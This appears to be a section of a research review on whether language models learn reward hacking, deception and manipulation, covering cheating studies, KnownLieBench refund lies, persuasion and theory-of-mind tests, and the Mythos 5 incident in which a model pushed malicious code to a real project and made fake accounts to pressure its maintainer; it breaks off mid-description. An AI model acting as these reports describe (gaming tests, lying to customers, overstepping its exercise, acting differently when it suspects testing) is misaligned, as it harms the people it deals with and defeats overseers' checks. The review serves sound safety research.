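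In the UK AI Security Institute study mentioned earlier, Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models. Nearly all of the models learned to cheat when their instructions described the cheats, even though the instructions also forbade using them. When the models knew about the cheats only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent and mostly confined to two tests, one of which measured whether a model would frame a colleague.

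| Model that learned to cheat | Framed a colleague | Gave misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters, first run | 65% | 2.5% |
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters, second run | 39% | 3.5% |
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters, first run | 25% | 2.1% |
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters, second run | 15% | 2.7% |

The framing of colleagues is the result closest to manipulation, because framing somebody means causing a false belief about them. The coding reward had nothing to do with colleagues. Yet models of both sizes framed them significantly more often than models that had gone through the same training with the cheats disabled. However, two runs that differed only in their random starting point had framing rates of 65% and 39%. For the larger Olmo model, reading the documents had also increased misbehaviour before any reward was involved.

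A third group, Yudelson and Ivanov, found no such effect. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they trained GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding environments without telling them about any cheats. Both models found cheats anyway. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. When it couldn't edit the tests, it learned to replace the program that ran them with one that always reported success.

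The models then cheated more often on tasks unlike those in training, including a chess game and a task where they could take more processors than they were allowed. But they did not try very hard to cheat. In a maze task, they could have found and exploited the file that calculated the reward, but they seldom looked for it. Training made essentially no difference in tests of general character, sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them, not a general drive for reward. In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, the models resemble a mixture of narrow drives more than a fitness-seeker.

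Several differences might explain why Anthropic's models changed so much more, including the models, the documents and the variety of cheats. Yudelson and Ivanov hypothesize that a model may come to see itself as a cheater if only a few cheats work, whereas a wide variety may teach it separate techniques. A reader added that other groups had tried and failed to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding cheating, and had published nothing, so the published studies may make the effect look more common than it is.

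There is better evidence for a narrower effect, in which cheating spreads from one coding task to another. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in a simple setting also cheated on harder programming problems, though less often. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that character training did not prevent a smaller GPT-OSS model from learning to cheat, even though the model had first practised following rules or values.

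### Cheating after seeing somebody else do it

A model can also start cheating without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct programs failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task honestly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

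Most of the 17 experiments used an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams, without changing their weights. Each team had a shared record that showed every teammate's code from the previous round and whether it had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

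Agents seem to have treated acceptance partly as permission. Among agents that worked alone with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 in a comparable group that didn't see the sentence. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the record of an accepted cheat also showed that an audit had reversed the decision. But permission can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and about a third of the agents that saw the rejected code still cheated. The code showed them how to pass a test that no correct program could pass.

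The effect depended heavily on what the agent could see. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% of the time for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

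This weakens the assumption, used in the calculation for rare lies, that each assistant has the same starting probability of lying in every setting. The same model can cheat rarely in one setting and almost always in another. If developers trained agents in teams with a shared record, one accidental cheat could lead to many more, which reward could then strengthen. However, Vaid's study can't show that the cheating was new to these models, because their earlier training may already have rewarded it.

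Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. It is unclear how much the suggestions influenced the agents, because they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

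### From cheating on tests to misleading people

An agent only has to read a faulty test to write a program that satisfies it. The program misleads anyone who trusts the result, but the agent doesn't have to consider what anyone believes. An assistant that misleads a user about a contract has to judge which claims the user will accept, and may have to overcome stronger training against lying to people. So a model could cheat on tests constantly and still be honest in conversation. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model that Anthropic researchers trained to do roughly this, reward hacking when it coded and behaving well in chats.

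*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was trained to exploit flaws in its reward. Training it only to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training it only on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. This is the most direct evidence that cheating on tasks can make a model more likely to tell people what they want to hear. But the model was already sycophantic more than a third of the time, so the coding reward strengthened a common behaviour rather than creating a new form of manipulation. Detectors trained to recognise one behaviour were only slightly better than chance at recognising the other, which suggests that the two look quite different inside the network.

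A model's predictions about what its grader will reward might also lead it to manipulate. Højmark and colleagues applied their measure of reward-seeking to two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. In the one based on GPT-OSS, the average gap in favour of the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less. Learning to cheat can therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general. This would affect people's beliefs if the model predicted that graders would reward a false report, as the late version of o3 did in one test about falsifying regulatory records. But the researchers measured only coding style in the two reward-hacking models, so whether learning to cheat also made them less honest is untested.

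A model may also start to reason about oversight without having learned to cheat. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied the same o3 training run and found that the model thought more and more about how it might be graded or monitored, including in honesty tests that were not part of its training. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout. In one test, the model answered a survey in private and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. It reasoned that the board "can't check. So we can lie", then wondered whether a hidden evaluation would compare the two versions. Such reasoning could lead a system to a lie it had never tried. Yet the model misbehaved in this test about as often at the end of the run as at the beginning, although it thought much more about who might be watching.

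## Do today's models deceive when only the situation rewards it?

A released model often works under instructions that give it a reason to mislead someone. For example, a company may tell a customer-service model to keep refunds low. The model's weights no longer change, so reward can't teach it to lie about refunds, but it may still lie if it adopts the company's goal and lying would serve that goal. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers put models in situations like this and counted how often the models deceived people without being told to.

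### Denying customers what a company owes them

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which a model plays a customer-service agent. Its 112 cases cover retail refunds, airline refunds, security deposits, subscription cancellations, billing disputes, health-insurance claims, vehicle recalls and debt collection. A real law or a retailer's published policy determines the right answer in each case. The customer is in the right in 64 cases, and the other 48 test whether a model can recognise a justified refusal.

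A false denial could be an honest mistake, so the researchers first test whether the model can work out what the customer is entitled to from the policy and the customer's record. They tell it in the prompt that no customer is present and nothing is at stake. They count only the cases it gets right towards its lying score. Every model with reported results passed at least 89% of these checks when the customer was in the right.

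The model then handles the same case as a live chat, under one of three private instructions. The honest instruction tells it to follow the policy accurately. The incentive instruction gives it a business motive and never mentions lying. For refunds, it says that paying out cash will count against the agent's performance record and that the agent should avoid it "by any means available to you". The third instruction tells the model to deny the refund and invent a plausible reason, and includes examples.

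Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the customer and can look up the policy. GPT-5.1 judges the conversation and must quote any false claim from the agent's messages. On 60 conversations that people also labeled, the judge agreed with them 93% of the time, though they rejected about 9% of the lies it reported.

One customer had bought a charging station that arrived without its power adapter and wanted a refund to a Visa card. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote in its private reasoning that it needed to issue a refund "without giving in to their request". It then told the customer that people closing their accounts could receive store credit instead of a card refund, a rule it had made up.

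### The same motive in 18 models

On average, the 18 models lied in about 24 to 25% of cases when they had only the business motive, and in about 69% when the prompt told them to deceive. When the prompt told them to be honest, no model with reported results lied in more than 2.1% of cases, so the conflicting instructions account for nearly all the lies. The table shows how some of the models behaved when the customer was distrustful.

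| Model | Lied with a business motive only | Lied when told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3% | 83% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 36% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied about equally often when told to, but without that instruction DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied nearly six times as often as Gemini-2.5-Flash. The two models differ in their propensity to lie rather than their ability. For GPT-5.5, however, the right-hand column measures refusal, and a model that won't lie when told to may still be able to.

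GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 never lied with the business motive alone. GPT-5.5 had about 192 opportunities to lie, because it faced the 64 relevant cases at three levels of customer trust. If those opportunities were independent, a model that lied 1.5% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of never lying. In the earlier calculation for rare lies, training quickly made lying common from a starting rate of only 1%, so a perfect score on this test doesn't show that lying is too rare for training to reinforce.

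The lying rates also include more than flat denials. The judge counted invented fees and deadlines as lies, though the knowledge check doesn't cover them. In about a third of the conversations with a lie, the agent also mentioned at some point the option the customer was entitled to. Excluding that third lowers the average lying rate for the 15 models with stored transcripts from 21.9% to 14.7%.

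The wording of the business motive also matters, because an employee whose manager says to avoid refunds by any means available might reasonably take this as permission to lie. KnownLieBench therefore measures how a model weighs its employer's goal against honesty towards a customer. It doesn't show that a model would develop a goal of deceiving customers on its own, and the model isn't rewarded if the lie works.

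Even so, the results weaken the argument that models will rarely try lying during training. If a company trained one of these models under such a prompt, the model would often lie from the start. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, including that users never check, a model that starts by lying 24% of the time would lie half the time after about nine training steps.

### Trusting customers

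The customer began with high, medium or low trust in the agent. A trusting customer was told to give the agent the benefit of the doubt, while a distrustful one tended to look up the policy and push back. The agent could only infer the trust level from the conversation.

The researchers analyzed the 11 models that lied to distrustful customers in at least 20% of cases. With the business motive alone, these models lied in about 38% of cases, whatever the customer's initial trust. But about 58% of lies to trusting customers succeeded, compared with 18% of lies to distrustful ones. Trusting customers caught 32% of the lies, while distrustful customers caught 72%. In most areas, a lie succeeded only if the customer missed it and failed to get what the company owed them. Multiplying the average lying rate by the average success rates suggests that distrustful customers lost out to a lie in roughly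 7% of cases and trusting customers in roughly 22%.

Higher success among trusting customers is unsurprising, since their instructions told them to accept plausible explanations. The constant rate of lying is more informative, because a policy that maximised the company's gain would lie more to people who don't check, as in the example of the assistant that reports on its own work. These models either couldn't distinguish customers who would check from those who wouldn't, or didn't act on the difference. By contrast, the models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to treat gullible users differently.

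### Training on the same cases

In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on some of the cases and tested it on others. They rewarded some copies when the company got the outcome it preferred, and other copies when the customer got the right one. One training method had the model imitate the best-scoring conversations, and another had it learn from pairs of better and worse conversations.

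Before training, the model lied in 51% of the test cases that had a business motive. Training it to imitate conversations that ended well for the customer clearly reduced this to 40%. Using conversations that ended well for the company instead left it at 52%. Even when the researchers rewarded copies of the model directly for lying, the rate rose only from that batch's baseline of 47% to between 52 and 55%, which was within the margin of error. Fifty steps of GRPO, the group-comparison method, changed the rate by only two percentage points in either direction. Results for a larger Qwen model were in the same direction but too imprecise to confirm the pattern.

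This doesn't necessarily contradict the calculation of nine steps, which assumed that lies are rewarded. Only 10% of the untrained model's conversations ended the way the company wanted, compared with 49% the way the customer wanted. The simulated customer caught 68% of the model's lies, so most of them probably weren't rewarded. The Old Bailey juror, by contrast, couldn't check any evidence, and training against it greatly increased fabrication.

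The training was also limited. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, used two random seeds for each method, and did not tune the training settings. They caution that other training could still increase lying. One kind of training made lies more successful without making them more frequent. After the model had imitated conversations chosen by whether they contained a lie, its lies under the honest instruction succeeded about 77% of the time, up from 41%. This happened whether the researchers had favoured the lying conversations or the honest ones, so the cause was probably the training conversations themselves rather than the direction of the reward.

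### Persuasion without a motive

The agents in KnownLieBench had a reason to mislead. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model tries to change people's minds when its instructions give it no reason to. It reused 600 claims from an earlier study in which models were asked to persuade, but removed that instruction. A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and a judge decided whether the model's reply tried to persuade the user of it.

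The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, often tried to persuade the user. It argued for 91% of harmless factual claims, 78% of controversial ones and 59% of harmless opinions. It also argued for 25% of claims in favour of weakening human control and 23% of conspiracy theories, but for none of the plainly harmful claims, such as that the user should kidnap someone. Not all of this is manipulation, since correcting a mistaken user also counts as an attempt to persuade.

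Chang and colleagues then tried *steering*, which shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with a trait while the model writes. Steering towards evil, flattery or making things up changed the model's character as expected but had no consistent effect on how often it tried to persuade. Even steering in a direction built from examples of persuasion had little effect.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained the model on about 1,000 arguments for harmless claims, after removing all the arguments that an earlier team had written to be deceptive. The model then argued for conspiracy theories 59% of the time, up from 23%, and for plainly harmful claims 4% of the time, up from zero. A developer who wanted only a model that was better at sales could end up with one that promotes conspiracy theories without being asked. The experiment used one small model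 and counted attempts to persuade, but didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

### Is manipulativeness a stable trait?

The wide spread in KnownLieBench invites a ranking of models from honest to dishonest. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found that such rankings change with the task. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings:

- In *bargaining*, two agents split 100 tokens according to how much each claims to value them.
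- In *debate*, the model argues for a false claim in front of three jurors.
- In *village commons*, agents decide how much to contribute to a shared pool.
- In *sales*, the model answers a buyer's questions about a product that may be defective.
- In *committee*, the model has a secret tie to one of four candidates.
- In *inbox triage*, the model sorts a user's email under a hidden instruction that discourages it from passing on messages about a certain topic.

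In each setting, the researchers varied how far the instructions allowed manipulation, how large the incentive was, and how much manipulation would help. They then ranked the models by how much they manipulated on each of the first five tasks, under the instructions that permitted it. The average rank correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.055, where 1 would mean that both tasks put the models in the same order. For example, the model that manipulated most in debate did so least in sales.

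With only six models, each of these correlations is imprecise, and the tasks measure different things. The debate score depends on how far the jurors' beliefs move, so it reflects skill as well as willingness. The village score counts tokens that an agent keeps for itself, which it can do without deceiving anyone. Some of the disagreement between rankings must come from these differences. Still, a model's score for honesty about refunds poorly predicts how it will behave when it sells a car.

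Zaman and colleagues also found that incentives had the clearest effect when they changed the payoffs within the task. In bargaining, an agent could lose tokens for misstating what it valued. When the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain by lying, five of the six models almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 lied about as often as before. In four other tasks, the incentive was only a statement in the prompt, for example about the agent's performance metric, and it had little effect on average. Zaman and colleagues conclude that merely stating an incentive doesn't change behaviour.

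That conclusion is too broad. In inbox triage, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded about as strongly to the stated incentive as to permission to manipulate, which the average across six models obscures. KnownLieBench also only stated a business motive, and lying rose from almost nothing to about a quarter of cases. The results may differ because KnownLieBench compared agents that had a goal conflicting with the customer's interests to agents that had no such goal, whereas the stated incentives in the other study mostly reinforced a goal that the agent already had. Whether a model has a conflicting goal seems to matter more than how high the stakes stated in the prompt are.

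In the sales task, models also misled buyers more often when the product was so bad that an honest answer would lose the sale. Product quality affected the rate of misleading answers more than three times as much as the instructions did.

### Capability or training?

More capable models might be more manipulative, and one comparison partly supports this. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a private objective and had them advise a simulated user in 1,000 conversations about matters such as purchases, life plans and emotional troubles. A judge scored each conversation for 15 manipulative strategies, based on the model's messages and written reasoning. Of the five models that users rated highest for general quality, four also had the highest manipulation scores: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini-3.1-pro and Kimi-K2.6. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored much lower for manipulation.

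KnownLieBench shows no simple trend with capability either. Gemini-3.5-Flash lied more than the older Gemini-2.5-Flash, but the small Llama-3.1-8B lied more than Llama-3.3-70B, and GPT-5.5 didn't lie at all. Every model received the same prompts, so the motive alone can't explain the differences. The most likely explanation is training, because developers differ in how strongly they train models to be honest and to follow instructions from the companies that deploy them. But these comparisons can't isolate the effect of training, because the models also differ in size, data and design.

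### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

The customers and jurors in these tests were simulated, but in July 2026 a model tried to deceive a real person during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

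UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case. During an exercise, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The model chose on its own to deceive the maintainer as a way to finish the exercise. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

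In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. The researchers restarted the model from a summary of its work just before it submitted the code, this time without real internet access. They added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 pieces of evidence. When the summary also told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

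The model often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete tasks.

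The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did also affects how to interpret KnownLieBench. The benchmark checks that a model can state the truth when nothing is at stake, but the model might not consider that truth, or might explain it away, when working towards a goal. Although the customer loses the refund either way, some of the lies in KnownLieBench could therefore be closer to self-serving error than to deliberate deceit.

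GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never lied about refunds, but they often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. One likely reason is that they started from a summary in which the attack was already under way, whereas each customer-service agent started with a fresh request, and a model may continue a deception that it wouldn't begin.

### Do low rates reflect honesty or recognition of a test?

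Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table also shows the main reason models gave in their reasoning when they did not try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
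| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack if the setting were easier or if it were more skilled.

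Claude Opus 5.5's score is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of its runs that the exercise might be a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The newer Anthropic models wrote this much more often, and they also attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had become better behaved or better at detecting tests.

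Suspicion that a scenario is simulated can also increase bad behaviour. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it believed that no outsider existed, its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack a real one. But Mythos 5 wrongly described its target as simulated during the real incident. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model states that it is in a simulation.

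The same doubts apply to tests of lying. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether their models recognised that they were being tested. In KnownLieBench, a fictional company gives the agent a private note about avoiding refunds and tells it never to reveal the note, which might well make a capable model suspicious. Some models might then be honest because they suspect their honesty is being tested, while others might lie because they think the customer is fictional.

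A model that thinks it is being tested also has a stronger incentive to be honest. Like the assistant that reports on its own work, it benefits most from honesty when somebody is likely to check its claims, and it has reason to assume that a tester will check nearly all of them. It could therefore get a perfect score and still lie to ordinary customers who rarely check.

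## How well must a system understand people in order to manipulate them?

A system that gives accurate answers only to people who check its claims has to identify those people. Not all manipulation requires this judgement, because a system can learn to mislead people without representing their beliefs.

### Learned habits and new plans

Training can make an assistant's false claims of success more common even if the assistant has no idea what its users believe. It doesn't need to estimate how often users check its claims, because the ratings already reflect that. In the experiment where a favourite colour marked the exploitable users, the model only had to learn a correlation between colour and ratings.

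*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of deception model-free, because an agent learns it by trial and error. In model-based deception, the agent works out how another agent draws conclusions and exploits that. The paper notes that systems like AlphaGo learned ruses without an explicit model of the opponent, and that such systems are sometimes easy to trick. An assistant that learned by trial and error to lie to users who check half of its claims would have a similar weakness, because it would keep lying to users who check four-fifths of them until further training corrected it.

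A system that plans a new manipulation has no earlier reward to guide it, so it has to predict what the observer will believe after a message and what they will do as a result. Planning avoids the exploration problem only to the extent that these predictions are accurate.

### What it costs to misjudge the observer

The assistant that reports on its own work received a reward of 0.3 for admitting that it had failed a task, and an expected reward of $0.9(1-c)$ for falsely claiming success, where $c$ is the chance that the user checks. Lying therefore had the higher expected reward when $c$ was below two-thirds. An assistant that plans has to estimate $c$, and its estimate can be too high or too low.

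| Assistant's estimate of $c$ | True $c$ | What the assistant does | What it earns | What the other choice would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Reports the failure | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Claims success | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The assistant in the top row has an incentive to lie but doesn't, because it thinks its users are more careful than they are. The assistant in the bottom row lies and ends up worse off. How well a system models observers therefore affects both whether it acts on the incentive and whether it succeeds.

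An assistant that lies too much gets poor ratings, which can correct its estimate. Excessive caution may last longer, because the assistant gets no ratings for the lies it avoids, so its own ratings don't correct its estimate.

Observers also differ from one another. Suppose half of the users check 50% of false claims and the other half check 80%. After a failure, an assistant that always reports honestly earns 0.3, one that always lies earns 0.315, and one that lies only to the careless half earns 0.375. If the assistant sorts users correctly with probability $a$, it earns

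$$0.24 + 0.135a$$

This exceeds 0.315 once $a$ is above about 56%, so even a crude ability to tell users apart can make selective lying worthwhile. Similarly, the simulated news recommenders changed their users more under selection only when their accuracy was above 60%.

### Beliefs about beliefs

To mislead a suspicious person, a system also has to account for the suspicion. Researchers study this with *interactive partially observable Markov decision processes*, or interactive POMDPs. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent can't see everything that matters, so it acts on probabilities and updates them as evidence comes in. In the interactive version, the agent is also uncertain about other agents, including what they want and believe. Those beliefs can be about the first agent, so beliefs can nest inside one another.

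Alon and colleagues simulated a buyer and a seller, each of which models the other as reasoning one level less deeply than itself. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees this choice and the distances to both fruits, but not how much the buyer likes each one. The seller then sets prices, and the buyer buys one more fruit. The values of the two fruits to the buyer add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices.

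| Agent | Whom it expects to face | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Naive buyer | Nobody | Takes the fruit with the best value after subtracting the walk |
| Trusting seller | Naive buyer | Infers the buyer's tastes from the choice and charges more for the favourite |
| Deceptive buyer | Trusting seller | Sometimes takes the fruit it likes less, to make its favourite cheaper |
| Sceptical seller | Deceptive buyer | Discounts or ignores choices that the buyer could be faking |
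| Deeper buyer | Sceptical seller | Finds little room for further deception |

The naive buyer looks only at $r(a) - d(a)$, the value of fruit $a$ minus the distance to it. The deceptive buyer adds what it expects to gain later:

$$Q(a) = r(a) - d(a) + \mathbb{E}\left[r(i) - m(i) \mid a\right]$$

Here $i$ is the fruit the buyer will buy later, and $m(i)$ is the price the seller will set after seeing choice $a$. The buyer calculates this price by simulating the seller's reasoning.

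Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. If we leave out the random noise in the model's choices, the naive buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. The seller concludes that anyone who walks so far must value oranges at 9 or more, and charges 9. The buyer gains another 0.5, for a total of 1. The deceptive buyer eats the apple and loses 0.5. The seller now thinks the buyer, if anything, prefers apples, and charges about 5 for each fruit. The buyer then buys the orange and gains about 4.5, for a total of about 4.

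The simulation's designers didn't program any buyer to deceive. The buyers all have the same payoffs and differ only in how deeply they model the seller. Alon and colleagues found that the deceptive buyer's first choice revealed considerably less about its tastes than the other buyers' first choices did, especially when one fruit was near. They stress that modelling another mind doesn't produce deception by itself. It does here because the buyer gains what the seller loses. A tutor who models a pupil's mistaken beliefs can use the same skill to correct them.

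When the buyer chooses a very near fruit, the sceptical seller ignores the choice and charges the same for both fruits. This protects it from a false belief, but it still doesn't know what the buyer likes. The deeper buyer can mislead this seller only slightly, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away. In this game, then, most of the gain from modelling the observer comes at the first level. Further levels also take a lot of computation, because the number of decision problems to solve grows exponentially with depth.

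### When deeper modelling backfires

*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that misjudge how sophisticated their partner is. In each of 12 rounds, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money, and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing.

The simplest senders either make random offers or bargain mechanically, offering less after each acceptance and more after each rejection. A receiver that models these senders quickly works out which kind it faces. It rejects a mechanical sender's offers until they improve, and accepts any tolerable offer from a random sender, since rejecting it wouldn't change later offers.

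A sender that models this receiver makes itself look random. Mechanical senders start by offering nothing, so it opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4. The receiver gives up on bargaining, and the sender then offers the bare minimum round after round. A receiver that reasons even more deeply recognises the trick and pretends to be harder to please than it is, which leads some senders to raise their offers.

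But this deeper receiver does badly against a mechanical sender. It expects a cunning partner, and the sender's low opening offers don't fit that expectation, so it treats them as random. It then accepts most of them and never learns that rejecting them would have brought better ones. The overcautious assistant has a similar problem, because its mistaken estimate leads it to avoid the evidence that would correct the error.

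These agents compute near-optimal plans in tiny games whose rules they know. The simulations show that an agent with a reward to pursue and a good enough model of the observer can deceive without practice. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models plan this way.

### Can language models plan a change of belief?

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, built a persuasion game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target initially prefers a second proposal and would prefer the third if it knew everything. The persuader knows nine facts about the proposals, four of which the target doesn't know. The rules forbid false statements, so to win, the persuader has to mislead the target by revealing two particular facts and withholding others.

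The target was a program that chose whatever best fitted its goals and information, accepted statements as true, and described its goals or knowledge only when asked. The persuader could see the target's goals and knowledge in the *revealed* condition but had to ask about them in the *hidden* condition.

OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games, compared with 22% for human persuaders. In the hidden games, humans won 29%, which was 11 percentage points more than o1-preview. The model rarely asked the target what it knew and wanted, and often gave away too much in its opening message. A hint about asking questions did not fix this, but when the model had to choose on each turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80% of 20 hidden games. It could plan the deception once it had the information, so its main weakness was failing to ask for it.

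The same group then tested a newer model, o3, and replaced the program with people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of target. The table gives the share of games each persuader won.

| Target | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
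| Person playing assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program in the hidden condition, o3 did no better than chance. Two of the nine facts win the game and two lose it, so a persuader that reveals $n$ facts at random wins with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

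which is never more than 7.5%.

Yet o3 won about half of its hidden games against people, at least matching the human persuaders. It learned little about the people it was persuading. In the role-playing games, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game and disclosed 4.4 facts, while human persuaders disclosed 1.9. Moore and colleagues also fed o3's messages from the hidden games to the rational program, and against it o3 would have won only 2% of the time. People volunteered information, went along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose, and may have changed their minds about what mattered. A system can evidently persuade people with general-purpose arguments and many facts.

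Not every win was manipulation. In 19% of the role-playing games, the person made a choice that served their assigned values better than the program's choice would have. The samples were also small. The 94% figure comes from 18 games. The researchers excluded about two-thirds of the games in which people used their own values, mostly because the target's initial choice didn't match their stated values.

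In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026), Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues tested whether six models could produce specific beliefs in simulated characters without talking, by moving people and objects between rooms. For instance, a model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room after she has left it. To do this, the model has to let Liam see her there and then get him out before she leaves. Some goals involved one character's belief about another's belief.

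GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, though its results varied more between settings such as a hospital and a hotel. It did about as well at producing false beliefs as at answering questions about them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about one-eighth as high when it had to produce the beliefs as when it answered questions about them. The characters only watched what happened and never became suspicious, so the tasks test how well a system models trusting observers.

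Every model was also better at producing true beliefs than false ones, as were the humans. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment. But false beliefs are probably just harder to produce, since that requires controlling what someone doesn't see, and better planning could shrink the gap. o3 dates from April 2025 and GPT-5 is also no longer new, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may succeed where these models failed.

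### Can models predict how far a person will move?

Planning also requires some idea of how strongly a message will affect a real person. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as making the user dependent on it, or benign. People rated how much they agreed with a related statement, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation.

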